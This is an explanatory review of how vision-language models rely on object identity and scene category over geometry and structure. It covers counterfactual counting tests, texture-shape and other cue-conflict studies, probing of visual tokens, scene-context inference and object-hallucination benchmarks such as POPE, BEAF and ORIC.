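# Reliance on object identity and scene category over geometry and structure in vision-language models

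## How vision-language models read images, and what semantic anchoring means

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. VLMs are good at recognising what a picture shows, but they do worse on questions about how the thing is built, where its parts lie or which way it faces. For example, when shown a photograph of a dog edited to have five legs and asked how many legs the dog has, a VLM will often answer four. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time, three of them reasoning models and none with tools, on pictures of five-legged mammals. The models gave the right number of legs 2.50% of the time.

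Four is the canonical answer, meaning the one that is right for the usual form of the object. The edited photograph is a counterfactual image, meaning a familiar thing altered so that the canonical answer is wrong. Semantic anchoring means answering from the recognised identity of an object or scene when the question depends on its geometry or structure. Several other faults would also produce "four", so the dog may not be a case of semantic anchoring, even though it looks like one. Telling these faults apart takes some knowledge of how a picture gets into a language model.

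### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs chain together a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) describes a typical set-up, which divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels on a side. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors layer by layer, using information from one another. The connector then converts each vector x into the format that the language model uses for words. In this set-up, the connector is a very small network, W₂·GELU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, with two learned matrices and a simple non-linear function between them.

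The resulting vectors are the visual tokens, each representing a patch of the image. The language model receives them in one sequence with the tokens of the question, so 196 visual tokens and a 20-token question make a sequence of 216. The model handles visual tokens like any other tokens in the sequence, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for Qwen 2.5 VL. It then produces its answer one token at a time.

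Both the encoder and the language model use attention to mix information between positions. For each vector, the network computes a weight for every other vector it can attend to, then adds in their content in proportion to those weights. The weights depend on the vectors themselves, so training can teach the network which positions should use information from which others. As a result, a visual token corresponds to a place in the image but may also carry context from elsewhere, as *ConvCue* (2026) notes, so the token over a paw may carry information about the dog.

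The area of the image that each visual token covers varies between models. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into a single visual token. Qwen3.8 does the same, according to the AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026), so each of its visual tokens covers 32 by 32 pixels, and an image of 800 by 800 pixels becomes about 625 tokens. At that size, a dog's leg 20 pixels wide can easily share a token with part of the lawn. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models have five settings that cap the number of tokens per image at between 70 and 1,120 (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026).

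Not every VLM has a separate vision encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 instead uses a single matrix multiplication to feed raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model. Encoding still seems to happen inside the language model. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) finds that Gemma's early-to-middle layers behave as an implicit encoder.

### What contrastive training rewards

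Developers usually build a VLM by taking an existing vision encoder and an existing language model and training them to work together. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the connector between them, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all three parts on roughly two trillion more. In this kind of training, the model learns to predict text but not visual tokens. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that visual tokens are left out of the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

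The encoder has usually had an earlier education in matching pictures to captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced the best-known version, CLIP, and trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. The method takes a batch of N pairs, turns every image and every caption into a vector, and computes a similarity score s for each of the N × N possible pairings. For image i, whose true caption is also number i, the loss is

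−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. A matching term asks each caption to pick out its image, and the total is the average of the two. This is contrastive training: it pulls true pairs together and pushes false ones apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

The training loss falls when the encoder captures whatever distinguishes the right caption from the others in the batch, such as a breed of dog, a city, a style of painting or a number. If no caption in the batch depends on how many legs the dog has, encoding that number does not lower the loss on that batch. The training objective alone doesn't establish what an encoder ends up representing, which has to be measured.

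Training methods have also changed since 2021. Qwen3-VL uses an encoder from the SigLIP 2 family. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results than its predecessor on locating objects and on tasks that need a prediction for every part of the image. A few models don't use caption matching at all. For example, the image tokens of *Apertus 1.5* (2026) come from a network trained only to reconstruct pixels. The usual reason for keeping some link to language is practical. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compared a language-aligned encoder with DINOv3, which excels at purely visual tasks, and found that DINOv3 was slow to learn to work with the language model.

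### Identity, scene, geometry and structure

Suppose an image shows the five-legged dog in a kitchen, to the left of a stove. The object's identity is the kind of thing it is, a dog, and the scene category is the kind of place, a kitchen. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) uses eight scene categories, from bathroom to skyline, and records how strongly a single object predicts each one.

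A geometric property is a position, distance, angle, orientation, size or intersection, which one can measure without knowing what the picture shows. For example, anyone with a ruler could measure the gap between the dog's nose and the stove if the two points were marked. A structural property is the number of an object's parts and how they are arranged and connected. The dog, for example, has five legs, all joined to its body.

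Structure is harder to separate from identity than geometry is. Counting legs requires some idea of what a leg is, so it is reasonable for a model to use its knowledge of dogs to find them. But it should then count the legs in the image rather than recall how many dogs usually have.

An anchored answer can also be correct. Given a photograph of an ordinary dog, a model that counts the legs and a model that recalls how many legs dogs have will both answer four, so scores on ordinary photographs can't distinguish them. Researchers therefore build images with a cue conflict, in which two sources of evidence support different answers. In the edited photograph, recognizing the animal suggests four legs, while counting the visible legs gives five.

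### Four explanations for the same wrong answer

If the model answers four, the encoder may have lost the fifth leg before the language model could use it. Researchers check this with a probe, which is a simple classifier or similarity measure applied to a model's internal vectors to test what information they hold. If a probe trained to tell four legs from five does no better than guessing on the visual tokens, the encoder probably lost the detail, though a more sophisticated probe might still find it. An easier check is to enlarge the picture. *ResVision* includes a photograph of a shoe with four white stripes. At the original size, the shoe spans two visual tokens and the model counts three stripes. When the picture is enlarged four times, the shoe spans eight tokens and the model counts four stripes.

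The wrong answer for the shoe looked exactly like anchoring, because three is the canonical number for an Adidas-style logo, but magnification corrected it. Vo and colleagues scaled their images to 384, 768 and 1,152 pixels on the longer side and found that size had little effect. However, the error on the shoe in *ResVision* occurred at a width of 1,152 pixels, so their test does not rule out lost detail, at least for small logos.

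The fifth leg may also be present in the visual tokens but go unused by the language model. The sign of this is a readout gap, a difference between what a probe recovers from the internal vectors and what the model answers. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports one for a geometric property, the slant of a textured surface, which can be decoded from the vectors inside a VLM but is missing from its answers. *ResVision* gives a cleaner example, using counts of small shapes lined up in a strip ten tokens wide. A probe on Qwen3.8's visual tokens recovered the number perfectly, from 6 shapes up to 20. The language model did well with fewer than ten shapes but scored 0% on every test with more than ten. Object identity played no part in this failure, because the shapes were plain and had no usual number.

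I would not rely on probes alone, because the probe, unlike the language model, was trained specifically to make this distinction.

A stronger test is to change something inside the model and see whether its answer changes. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) did this in *CounterCount*. They increased the attention of 14 open-weight models to the parts each had to count, without adding new information. Accuracy on counterfactual images rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points, even with the best of twelve settings chosen for each model. So the models did leave some evidence unused, but this method recovers only a little of it.

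A third explanation is that the model cannot carry out the operation, such as counting, comparing or mentally rotating. Researchers can test this by asking for the same operation on things that have no canonical answer, and then for a different operation on the same picture. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the second kind of test on a small model of their own in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. They trained it to count up to 49 black stones on a Go board and up to 99 characters in a text. Given boards with 50 to 99 stones, it never gave the right number. Yet a probe on its encoder recovered the number without error, and the model could still judge correctly, more than 70% of the time, whether the number of stones matched the number of characters in a list.

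Pang and colleagues use two measures to locate counting errors. The "vision gap" is the difference between the probe's count and the true count, and the "language gap" is the difference between the probe's count and the model's answer. For a board with 75 stones, if the probe gives 75 and the model answers 49, the vision gap is 0 and the language gap is 26. This places the error after the encoder, but it doesn't show whether the language model failed to use the visual information, couldn't perform the required operation or was biased toward another answer.

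The remaining explanation is that the canonical answer overrode what the model had registered. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in ten open models, using pictures such as a blue banana, which a model may call yellow. The models' internal vectors encoded the blue about as strongly when the answer was wrong as when it was right. The margin between the two candidate answers in the final layer did predict whether the answer was right. Colour is neither geometry nor structure, but the same test would work for the number of legs.

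Most counting studies rely on a simpler sign, the pattern of the errors. Alzahrani and colleagues showed 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, pictures of familiar things with the wrong number of parts. They did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. With reasoning off, 49.5% of answers were correct, 39.1% were canonical (the usual number of parts) and 11.4% were wrong in some other way. The researchers argue that if the models were simply bad at counting, the errors would scatter over many numbers.

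That argument is only partly convincing, because a model that failed to encode the fifth leg, or could not count, might still guess four. Errors concentrated on the canonical answer show that the number came from the object's identity, but not that identity overrode good visual evidence. Showing that would require that a probe can recover the detail, that the model can perform the same operation on neutral shapes, and that it still gives the canonical answer.

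Vo and colleagues came close to running all of these checks on one small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. A probe on its vision encoder told four-legged from five-legged animals 95.26% of the time, while the full model scored 49.71%, about the 50% expected from guessing. Lost detail is therefore not the main problem. When the full model had to tell four plain rectangles from five, it scored 65.52%. The canonical answer is most plausible as an explanation for the drop of about 16 points from rectangles to animals, although rectangles are also a little easier for the probe. Knowledge about animals can't explain why the rectangle score is so poor, so at least two of the explanations hold at once.

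### How studies keep score

The examples in this table all use dogs. In the last three rows the question is "Does this dog have four legs?"

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of answers that are right | 45 right answers out of 60 give 75% |
| Chance level | Accuracy to expect from random guessing | 25% with four options, 50% with yes or no |
| Bias rate | Share of all answers to counterfactual images that give the canonical answer | "Four" for 39 of 100 five-legged dogs gives 39% |
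| True positive rate | Share of "yes" where yes is right | "Yes" for 100 of 100 four-legged dogs gives 100% |
| True negative rate | Share of "no" where no is right | "No" for 25 of 100 five-legged dogs gives 25% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate | (100% + 25%) / 2 = 62.5% |

The last three examples resemble a real result. When Vo and colleagues asked their five models yes/no questions of this kind about animals, logos, flags and other subjects, the models were right on 100% of the original images and 25.11% of the altered ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 62.6%. Plain accuracy can overstate a model's performance when most of the images are unaltered. On 90 images of ordinary dogs and 10 of altered ones, a model that always answers yes gets 90% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

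The bias rate is the share of all answers that are canonical. Some papers also report canonical answers as a share of errors, and the two figures can differ widely on the same data. Across the 16 models in *CounterCount*, canonical answers make up 39.1% of all answers and 77% of errors.

A model can also score near chance without guessing. LLaVA-OneVision-S scored 49.71% on the animals, but it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged ones.

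## Images in which visual cues conflict

In the image of the five-legged dog, the animal's identity conflicts with the number of legs a viewer can count. Most cue-conflict experiments are simpler. They present two visual cues that indicate different object categories and record which category the model names. Choosing the category that matches the shape doesn't necessarily show that a model can judge geometry, because the test only requires it to name the object.

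### Texture, local shape and global shape

The best-known conflict is between texture and shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four image classifiers sorted the images into 16 categories. The shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet photos. The other three classifiers scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

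The same researchers also tested silhouettes and edge drawings, on which the classifiers did much worse than people. But the classifiers were trained only on photographs, so the unfamiliar style could have caused the poor results. An image with conflicting cues looks more like a photograph and still makes the classifier choose between the cues.

The preference for texture came largely from the training images. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an overall shape, still had the correct ImageNet category among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. When the patch network was trained and tested on the repainted images, its top-five accuracy was only 10.0%, while a ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%.

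Shape can be local, like the curve of an ear, or global, like the arrangement of ears, trunk and legs. In 2018, Nicholas Baker and colleagues argued for the claim in their paper's title, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. In a later test, Baker and James Elder cut silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the two halves, which keeps the local outline but disrupts the global shape.

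Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, object that the flip leaves a symmetrical shape unchanged. Their own test uses 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs.

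The test covered 86 vision networks but no complete VLMs. A network trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.61%. A SigLIP encoder of the same design, trained on captions, scored 77.78%, although the two do about equally well on ordinary photographs. The best networks came close to the human score. Training on repainted pictures raised a network's shape bias but hardly changed its anagram score. Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise because a network has become worse at using texture, which is probably what happened there.

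Many VLMs, including Qwen3-VL, use encoders from the SigLIP family. Given SigLIP's good scores, when such a VLM misses the overall arrangement of an image, the most likely cause is not that its encoder generally fails to capture arrangement.

### Shape bias in vision-language models

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested VLMs of the time, such as GPT-4V, on the texture–shape images. None of these models reasoned before answering. Choosing from 16 lettered options, they had shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8%, far above ResNet-50's and far below people's.

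The paper also presents VLMs as more shape-biased than plain vision encoders, but its own figures support this only weakly. It compares 11 VLMs with the vision encoders they use. Five were more shape-biased than their encoder and six were less. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. So adding a language model changes which cue determines the answer, but it doesn't reliably favour shape.

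Changing the prompt also shifted the models' shape bias, which ranged from 49% to 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Asking about texture generally had more effect than asking about shape, perhaps because the models already favoured shape. The researchers also had a language model search for better prompts. Because the search used the test images themselves, it shows that such prompts exist but not that they would work on new images. Instructions only partly steer people as well. When Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shape and name the texture, their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%.

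In the three models whose probabilities the researchers could read cleanly, nearly all the probability went to one option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the top two options in only 17.7% of cases, so the losing cue usually did not come second. The researchers argue that the encoder's output held information about both cues and that the language model effectively dropped one of them.

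### Seven conflicts in open models

In November 2026, a group with some of the same members extended the method to seven conflicts in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026). They tested 15 open-weight models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families, with up to 38 billion parameters. Thinking was off, and each model answered with a single letter. The study did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. It also did not test texture against shape, so it doesn't update the 2024 figures.

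Each source picture shows a single object from one of 16 categories. For a conflict between two cues, the researchers made seven images for each ordered pair of different categories (16 × 15 = 240 pairs), or 1,680 in total. The colour conflict has three cues, and the researchers made three images for each ordered triple, or 10,080 in total. Every category appears equally often in every cue, so a model's bias toward answering "dog" does not favour any one cue.

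The bias toward a cue c is

Bias(c) = n(c) / [n(1) + … + n(N)]

where n(c) is the number of answers that name the object shown in cue c, and N is the number of cues. Suppose a model names the left object 900 times, the right object 700 times and an absent object 80 times. Its left bias is 900 / 1,600, or 56.25%.

Two of the conflicts involve the wave patterns that add up to form any image. Low-frequency waves are broad and carry the large regions of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry fine edges and detail. Each wave also has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. Phase therefore strongly affects where the contours lie.

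For comparison, people on a phone-based survey platform answered the same question, with ten answers per image. The table gives the bias toward the first cue in each row.

| Conflict | How the image combines the objects | People | 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | Side by side | 51.2% | 42.7–72.2% |
| Top or bottom | One above the other | 50.5% | 34.8–71.8% |
| Foreground or background | One partly covers the other | 59.5% | 51.5–56.5% |
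| Green, or red or blue | One object in each colour channel | 71.2% | 45.9–60.9% |
| Low or high frequency | Broad waves of one, fine waves of the other | 79.5% | 42.1–61.0% |
| Phase or amplitude | Phase of one, amplitude of the other | 97.4% | 98.7–100% |
| Object or text | A word printed over a different object | 67.5% | 29.4–99.0% |

The models don't share one overall pattern of biases, but they all lean the same way as people on phase, the foreground and the order of the colours (green, red, blue). They differ most on overlaid text, such as the word "bicycle" across a picture of a bear. Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters named the object 29.4% of the time, while the 27-billion version did so 96.5% of the time. InternVL3.5 improved similarly, from 39.5% at one billion parameters to 95.2% at 38 billion. This was the only bias that changed consistently with model size. The words distracted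 people more than they distracted the largest models.

### What prompts, examples and learned tokens can change

The researchers then tried to push each bias in a chosen direction, beginning with prompts. GPT-6 Luna revised the prompts over several rounds on one set of categories before a final test on another. When asked "Which option best describes the left half of the image?", every model tested named the left object at least 99.7% of the time, and the prompts for right, top and bottom did about as well. Prompts for the object or the text worked at least 90% of the time. So these models can use position to pick out an object, at least when the position is as coarse as half the picture.

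Prompts had much less effect elsewhere. When the prompt asked for the foreground or background, the bias toward it was between 53.1% and 77.7%. The colour biases barely changed. Asking for the amplitude object raised its share of all answers from 0.3% to 2.2%, while the share naming neither object rose from 4.1% to 28.6%, so the models mostly replaced a correct object with one that wasn't in the image. Larger models were easier to steer on average.

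Worked examples did worse than prompts. The researchers put five solved images before the question, all following one rule, such as "the answer is the bottom object". Gemma-4-E4B chose the bottom object 95.4% of the time, whether the examples' answer was always the bottom object or always the top one.

To find out why, the researchers asked the models to describe the examples and state the rule. With amplitude examples, the models described only the phase object and often decided that the given answers were wrong. With foreground, colour and frequency examples, they named the real rule in at most 5% of explanations and instead gave rules like "the most prominent object". With text examples, the models could state the rule but often didn't apply it. They named it in 74–100% of explanations, yet the four models chose the text in at most 39.1% of their valid answers.

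The researchers trained linear probes at every layer of four models to name the object in each cue. The best accuracy was 96–99% for left and right, top and bottom, and object and text, which are the conflicts that prompts control. It was at most 86% for foreground and background, 72% for the two frequency bands, 62% for phase and amplitude, and 49% for the colours. The researchers conclude that prompts fail where the information is hard to read from the visual tokens. This explanation fits the colour and amplitude results well. It fits the foreground results less well, because 86% is far above the roughly 6% expected from guessing among 16 categories, yet some models hardly responded to the prompt.

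The last method changes the encoder's processing without changing its weights. The researchers appended 32 learned vectors, called steering tokens, to the image patches of Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B. Inside the encoder these vectors exchange information with the patches through attention. The connector then merges them into eight tokens, and the language model receives four before the visual tokens and four after. Training adjusts only the 32 vectors, with a separate set for each target cue, to lower the loss

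L = −log p(t) − λ log [p(1) + … + p(N)]

Here p(t) is the probability of the target object, the sum covers all the objects in the image, and λ is usually 5. The first term rewards the target and the second penalises answers that name an absent object. If a model gives 0.2 to the target, 0.7 to its rival and 0.1 to absent objects, the loss is about 2.14. Swapping the target's and rival's probabilities lowers the loss to 0.88.

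On categories not used in training, steering tokens raised the foreground and background biases to between 96.9% and 99.3%, compared with at most 68.4% for prompts on the same two models. They raised the low-frequency bias to about 99%, and the high-frequency bias to 98.7% on InternVL and 87.4% on Qwen. The green bias rose on both models, reaching 86.2% on Qwen. The red and blue biases changed little, and the amplitude bias hardly changed at all.

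This result complicates the idea that the encoder loses detail. The probes did poorly on frequency, but the same frozen encoder could evidently pass on this information once 32 extra vectors changed how it processed the patches.

### What a forced choice leaves out

A bias score also depends on how strong the experimenters make each cue. In the frequency conflict, Gavrikov and colleagues gave the lowest 15% of the frequency range to one object and the rest to the other. When they moved the boundary to 5%, all four models tested chose the high-frequency object at least 98.7% of the time. At 30%, the same models chose the low-frequency object more than 92% of the time. A reported preference for low frequencies therefore means little unless the boundary is also reported. The wording of the question also affects the score. Qwen3.5-9B preferred the object to the text under all ten neutral wordings,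 but the rate ranged from 68.8% to 99.0%.

It is also impossible to tell from a single answer whether the model registered the cue it didn't choose. The researchers checked this by asking four models for one-sentence captions instead. For the spatial and text conflicts, the models mentioned nearly all of the objects present. For the colour and frequency conflicts, they often left objects out, and they never mentioned the amplitude object. So if two models have the same bias score, one could be choosing between two objects it recognises while the other names the only one it found.

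### Larger shapes made of scenery

Another way to avoid the forced choice is to ask about each cue separately. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024) did this with images in which the parts of a scene form a larger shape. The houses and streets of a medieval village might, for example, form the outline of an animal. They used an image generator to combine outlines of objects, logos and icons with 11 kinds of scene, and tested each model only on outlines it could name when they were shown alone. They asked for the shape, the scene or both, and checked whether the right word appeared in the answer, so a model that named the scene could still get credit for the shape.

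Most of the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, named the shape in only 10–30% of images, and nearly all were better at naming the scene. Human annotators named more than 95% of the shapes, but they had seen solved examples first, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Giving the models solved examples did not help them much.

Further training helped, at least for CLIP, the caption-trained encoder. The researchers trained it on five kinds of scene and tested it on six others. A linear probe on CLIP's existing vectors identified the right shape out of 16 only 22.36% of the time. Retraining the whole encoder raised this to as much as 73.00%. The images therefore contained information about the shapes, but the original encoder's vectors did not make it easy to extract.

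Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, found an even larger failure and a much simpler remedy. They hid words and objects in 112 scenes and showed them to 11 models, including reasoning models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy was between 0% and 5.36%. Telling the models what was hidden and asking whether it was there raised accuracy to 10.71% at best. Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels raised it to between 91% and 100%.

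Although low resolution normally makes fine structure harder to see, it helps here because the hidden figures are large and shrinking the image removes the small details that compete with them. Gavrikov and colleagues later saw a similar effect in Gemma-4-E4B. When they cut the number of visual tokens per image from 1,120 to 70, the model's preference for the low-frequency object rose from 42.1% to 80.5%.

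Li and colleagues attribute the failure both to over-reliance on high-level meaning and to repetitive local texture that hides the larger pattern. Shrinking the picture cannot separate these explanations, because a village reduced to 64 pixels loses its fine texture and also becomes much harder to recognise as a village. Only the loss of recognisability relates to semantic anchoring. Hiding the same figures in meaningless blobs would be a better test, because there would be no scene to name. If the models still missed the figures at full size, the problem would be scale. How a recognisable scene affects the judgement of objects inside it is a separate question, which experiments on scene context address more directly.

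### Recognising by shape and measuring shape

A model that found every hidden figure would show that it can use shape to name things, but not that it can measure shape. Hemmat and colleagues explain that shape is so useful for recognition because it stays the same when an object moves, turns or changes size. A good recogniser should therefore identify a cat wherever it sits and whichever way it faces. To do that, it can ignore position, orientation and size, which are the properties that a geometric question is about.

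In the anagram study, Doshi and colleagues compared the vectors that the encoder EVA-CLIP, one of the best performers, produced for different pairs of images. In the early layers, the vectors for a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces were more alike than those for two wolves made from different pieces. In the last layers, the vectors for the two wolves were more alike, and sharing pieces no longer made any difference. Across the 86 networks, those with higher anagram scores, and so greater sensitivity to the arrangement of parts, tended to group images more strongly by category.

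The details may still be encoded, since the comparison used one overall vector per image, not the patch vectors that a VLM usually receives, and Vo and colleagues' probe could still tell four legs from five. Even so, the result means that a high shape score is compatible with semantic anchoring. If the cat with elephant skin had a fifth leg, a model with a shape bias of 100% would correctly call it a cat from its outline, but might still answer four when asked how many legs it has. The original test could not detect this error because all 16 of its options were names of things.

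## Experiments on scene context

A VLM can learn from its training data which objects tend to appear in which scenes, such as stoves in kitchens. It may then use an object to identify the scene, or use the scene to answer a question about an object, and researchers have tested both.

### How objects and scenes predict each other

Human vision researchers use two conditional probabilities to measure associations between objects and scenes. Frequency, P(object|scene), is the share of images of a scene that contain the object. Specificity, P(scene|object), is the share of images containing the object that show the scene.

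Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs, including 100 of kitchens. Stoves appear in 80 of the kitchens and in 4 of the other photographs. The stove's frequency in kitchens is 80/100, or 80%, and its specificity for kitchens is 80/84, or about 95%. If chairs appear in 50 of the kitchens and 400 of the other photographs, their frequency is 50% but their specificity is 50/450, or about 11%, so a chair is weak evidence that a photograph shows a kitchen.

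Bayes' rule connects the two measures:

P(scene|object) = P(object|scene) × P(scene) / P(object)

For the stove, this gives 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.084, again about 95%. Specificity therefore depends on the mix of images. If the collection had only 10 kitchens, 8 of them with stoves, and the same 4 stoves elsewhere, the frequency would still be 80% but the specificity would fall to 67%. Another problem, which Greene (2013) points out in *Statistics of high-level scene context*, is that nearly a quarter of the labelled objects in the database occurred only once, so each had a specificity of 100% for the scene it appeared in.

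People can often name a scene from a single object. Wiesmann and Võ (2023), in *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization*, found that the object's specificity and frequency best predicted when they succeed. People's ratings of these two properties predicted success better than counts from labelled image databases did.

### What models infer from a single object

*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* reports a similar experiment on two open models from before 2026, LLaVA 1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B. The researchers took 2,392 object-scene pairs from 1,004 photographs. They showed the models each photograph whole, and then with everything except one object covered in grey. The models answered by picking from numbered lists, with no written reasoning.

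| Task | Image shown | Guessing | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the scene | Whole photograph | 12.5% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Name the scene | Object alone | 12.5% | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| Indoors or outdoors | Object alone | 50% | 93.8% | 85.0% |
| Name the object | Whole photograph | 12.5% | 62% | 91% |
| Name the object | Object alone | 12.5% | 71% | 76% |

Many of the models' wrong answers were reasonable. When the researchers accepted any scene in which that kind of object appeared at least once in their data, accuracy on lone objects rose to 85.5% for LLaVA and 84.7% for InternVL. Random guessing also succeeds more often under this looser rule, so these figures can't be compared with the 12.5% in the table.

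LLaVA named objects more accurately when they were shown without the background, which the researchers attribute to distraction. But the question about the whole photograph did not specify which object to name, and some of the wrong options may also have been in the photograph. That could explain part of the difference.

The researchers then fitted a regression to find out which object properties helped the models name the scene. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity roughly doubled each model's odds of naming the right scene. Frequency and size also helped. Whether the object was a large fixture, such as a stove, or a smaller object found near one, such as a pan, made no difference once the regression accounted for the other properties. The same was true of people in Wiesmann and Võ's study. People also find it easier to tell indoors from outdoors than to name the exact scene.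 For the indoor-outdoor task, size was by far the best predictor in both VLMs. The VLM study collected no human answers on the same images, so it shows that people and models have similar patterns of success but not that they are equally accurate.

A model can identify the scene even when it misidentifies the object. LLaVA named the right scene 41.8% of the time when it misidentified a lone object, compared with 65.6% when it identified the object correctly. For InternVL, the figures were 31.0% and 60.4%. The wrong options were all objects typical of other scenes, so a model that inferred the scene from its own wrong choice would usually have got the scene wrong too. Colour and texture may sometimes be enough to identify the scene, as when a patch of foliage suggests a forest.

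Some of the knowledge is also available without vision. When the researchers gave Qwen3-14B, the language model inside InternVL, only the object's name, it chose a plausible scene 94% of the time under the looser rule. The full InternVL, given a picture of the object, did so 85% of the time.

### What happens inside the models

The same study measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for each object's visual tokens with and without the background. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity averaged 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL across the layers of the language model. So the background considerably changes the object's vectors, although the object's pixels stay the same. The similarity was higher when the model answered correctly, in all three tasks and after controlling for the object's size.

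The researchers also applied the language model's final word-prediction step to the visual tokens at every layer, to score how strongly each token points to the name of the correct scene. They averaged the three highest scores in each image and measured how well this average separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.67 for LLaVA and 0.63 for InternVL at the first layer, and peaked at about 0.81 and 0.79. For the words "indoor" and "outdoor", InternVL reached 0.85 only in later layers, and LLaVA stayed below chance in most layers.

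The tokens of an image that shows only a stove can therefore indicate "kitchen" long before the model answers. The researchers did not test whether altering these signals changes the answers, so the result is a correlation.

### Absent objects that the scene suggests

Object hallucination is when a model reports an object that is not in the image. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced POPE, a widely used test for object hallucination, in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They asked five early VLMs six yes/no questions about each of 500 photographs, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions were about absent objects, which the researchers chose in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the data set, or from the objects that most often accompany those in the photograph.

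InstructBLIP's accuracy was 88.73% with random objects, 81.37% with common objects and 74.37% with objects that often appear alongside those in the image. MiniGPT-4 scored 77.83%, 68.30% and 66.60%. Objects that often appear alongside others tend to be common, so the drop from the common objects to these is the best estimate of the effect of context. It is 7 points for InstructBLIP and less than 2 for MiniGPT-4. The other three models answered yes to at least 95% of the questions, so their scores are almost no use for measuring this effect.

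Later work found more specific triggers. *SpurLens* (2025) identified a bird feeder as the strongest cue for LLaVA to report a bird that isn't there. *NoLan* (2026) looked for the source of the errors in LLaVA-1.5. In images where the full model hallucinated, its vision encoder could detect with high accuracy whether the object was present, which suggests that the fault occurs after the encoder. However, the test used POPE's randomly chosen objects, so it doesn't establish where errors caused by context arise.

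A stronger test is to remove an object from a photograph and ask a model whether the object is there, before and after the edit. For *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) made 1,727 edited images from 500 photographs, and human annotators corrected leftover shadows and fragments. A model gets credit only if it answers yes for the original and no for the edited version. LLaVA-1.5-13B did this for 24.3% of the removed objects, and the best model, Shikra, for 52.7%. Most of this problem is hidden in LLaVA's ordinary accuracy on the same data, which was 74.9%.

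These errors are partly due to a general tendency to answer yes, but LLaVA's tendency was too weak to explain all of them. It answered yes for 72.2% of the removed objects, while its published precision and recall imply a rate of only about 34% for absent objects overall. The remaining scene is the most likely cause of the difference, though traces of the editing could also contribute. *BEAF* did not compare objects that suit their scenes with objects that don't, so it can't separate these two causes.

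### Objects in unexpected places

*DASH* (2025) found that object hallucination persisted when models saw a much wider range of web images, although some researchers believed by then that it was no longer a problem. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested whether misleading scenes could make models miss objects that are there and report objects that aren't. In one of their examples, GPT-5 recognises a computer mouse in an office but misses a train in the same picture. In another, it reports a ball on a baseball field that has none.

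The ORIC test has 2,000 yes/no questions about 1,000 photographs. To choose objects that were present, the researchers gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects in a photograph, asked whether a smaller one would also be there, and kept those for which it wrongly predicted no. To choose absent objects, they used CLIP to find things that would suit a similar photograph. GPT-5 scored 88.60% on POPE and 78.75% on ORIC, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 88.04% and 79.61%. The standard prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and asking for it made Qwen3-VL-8B slightly worse.

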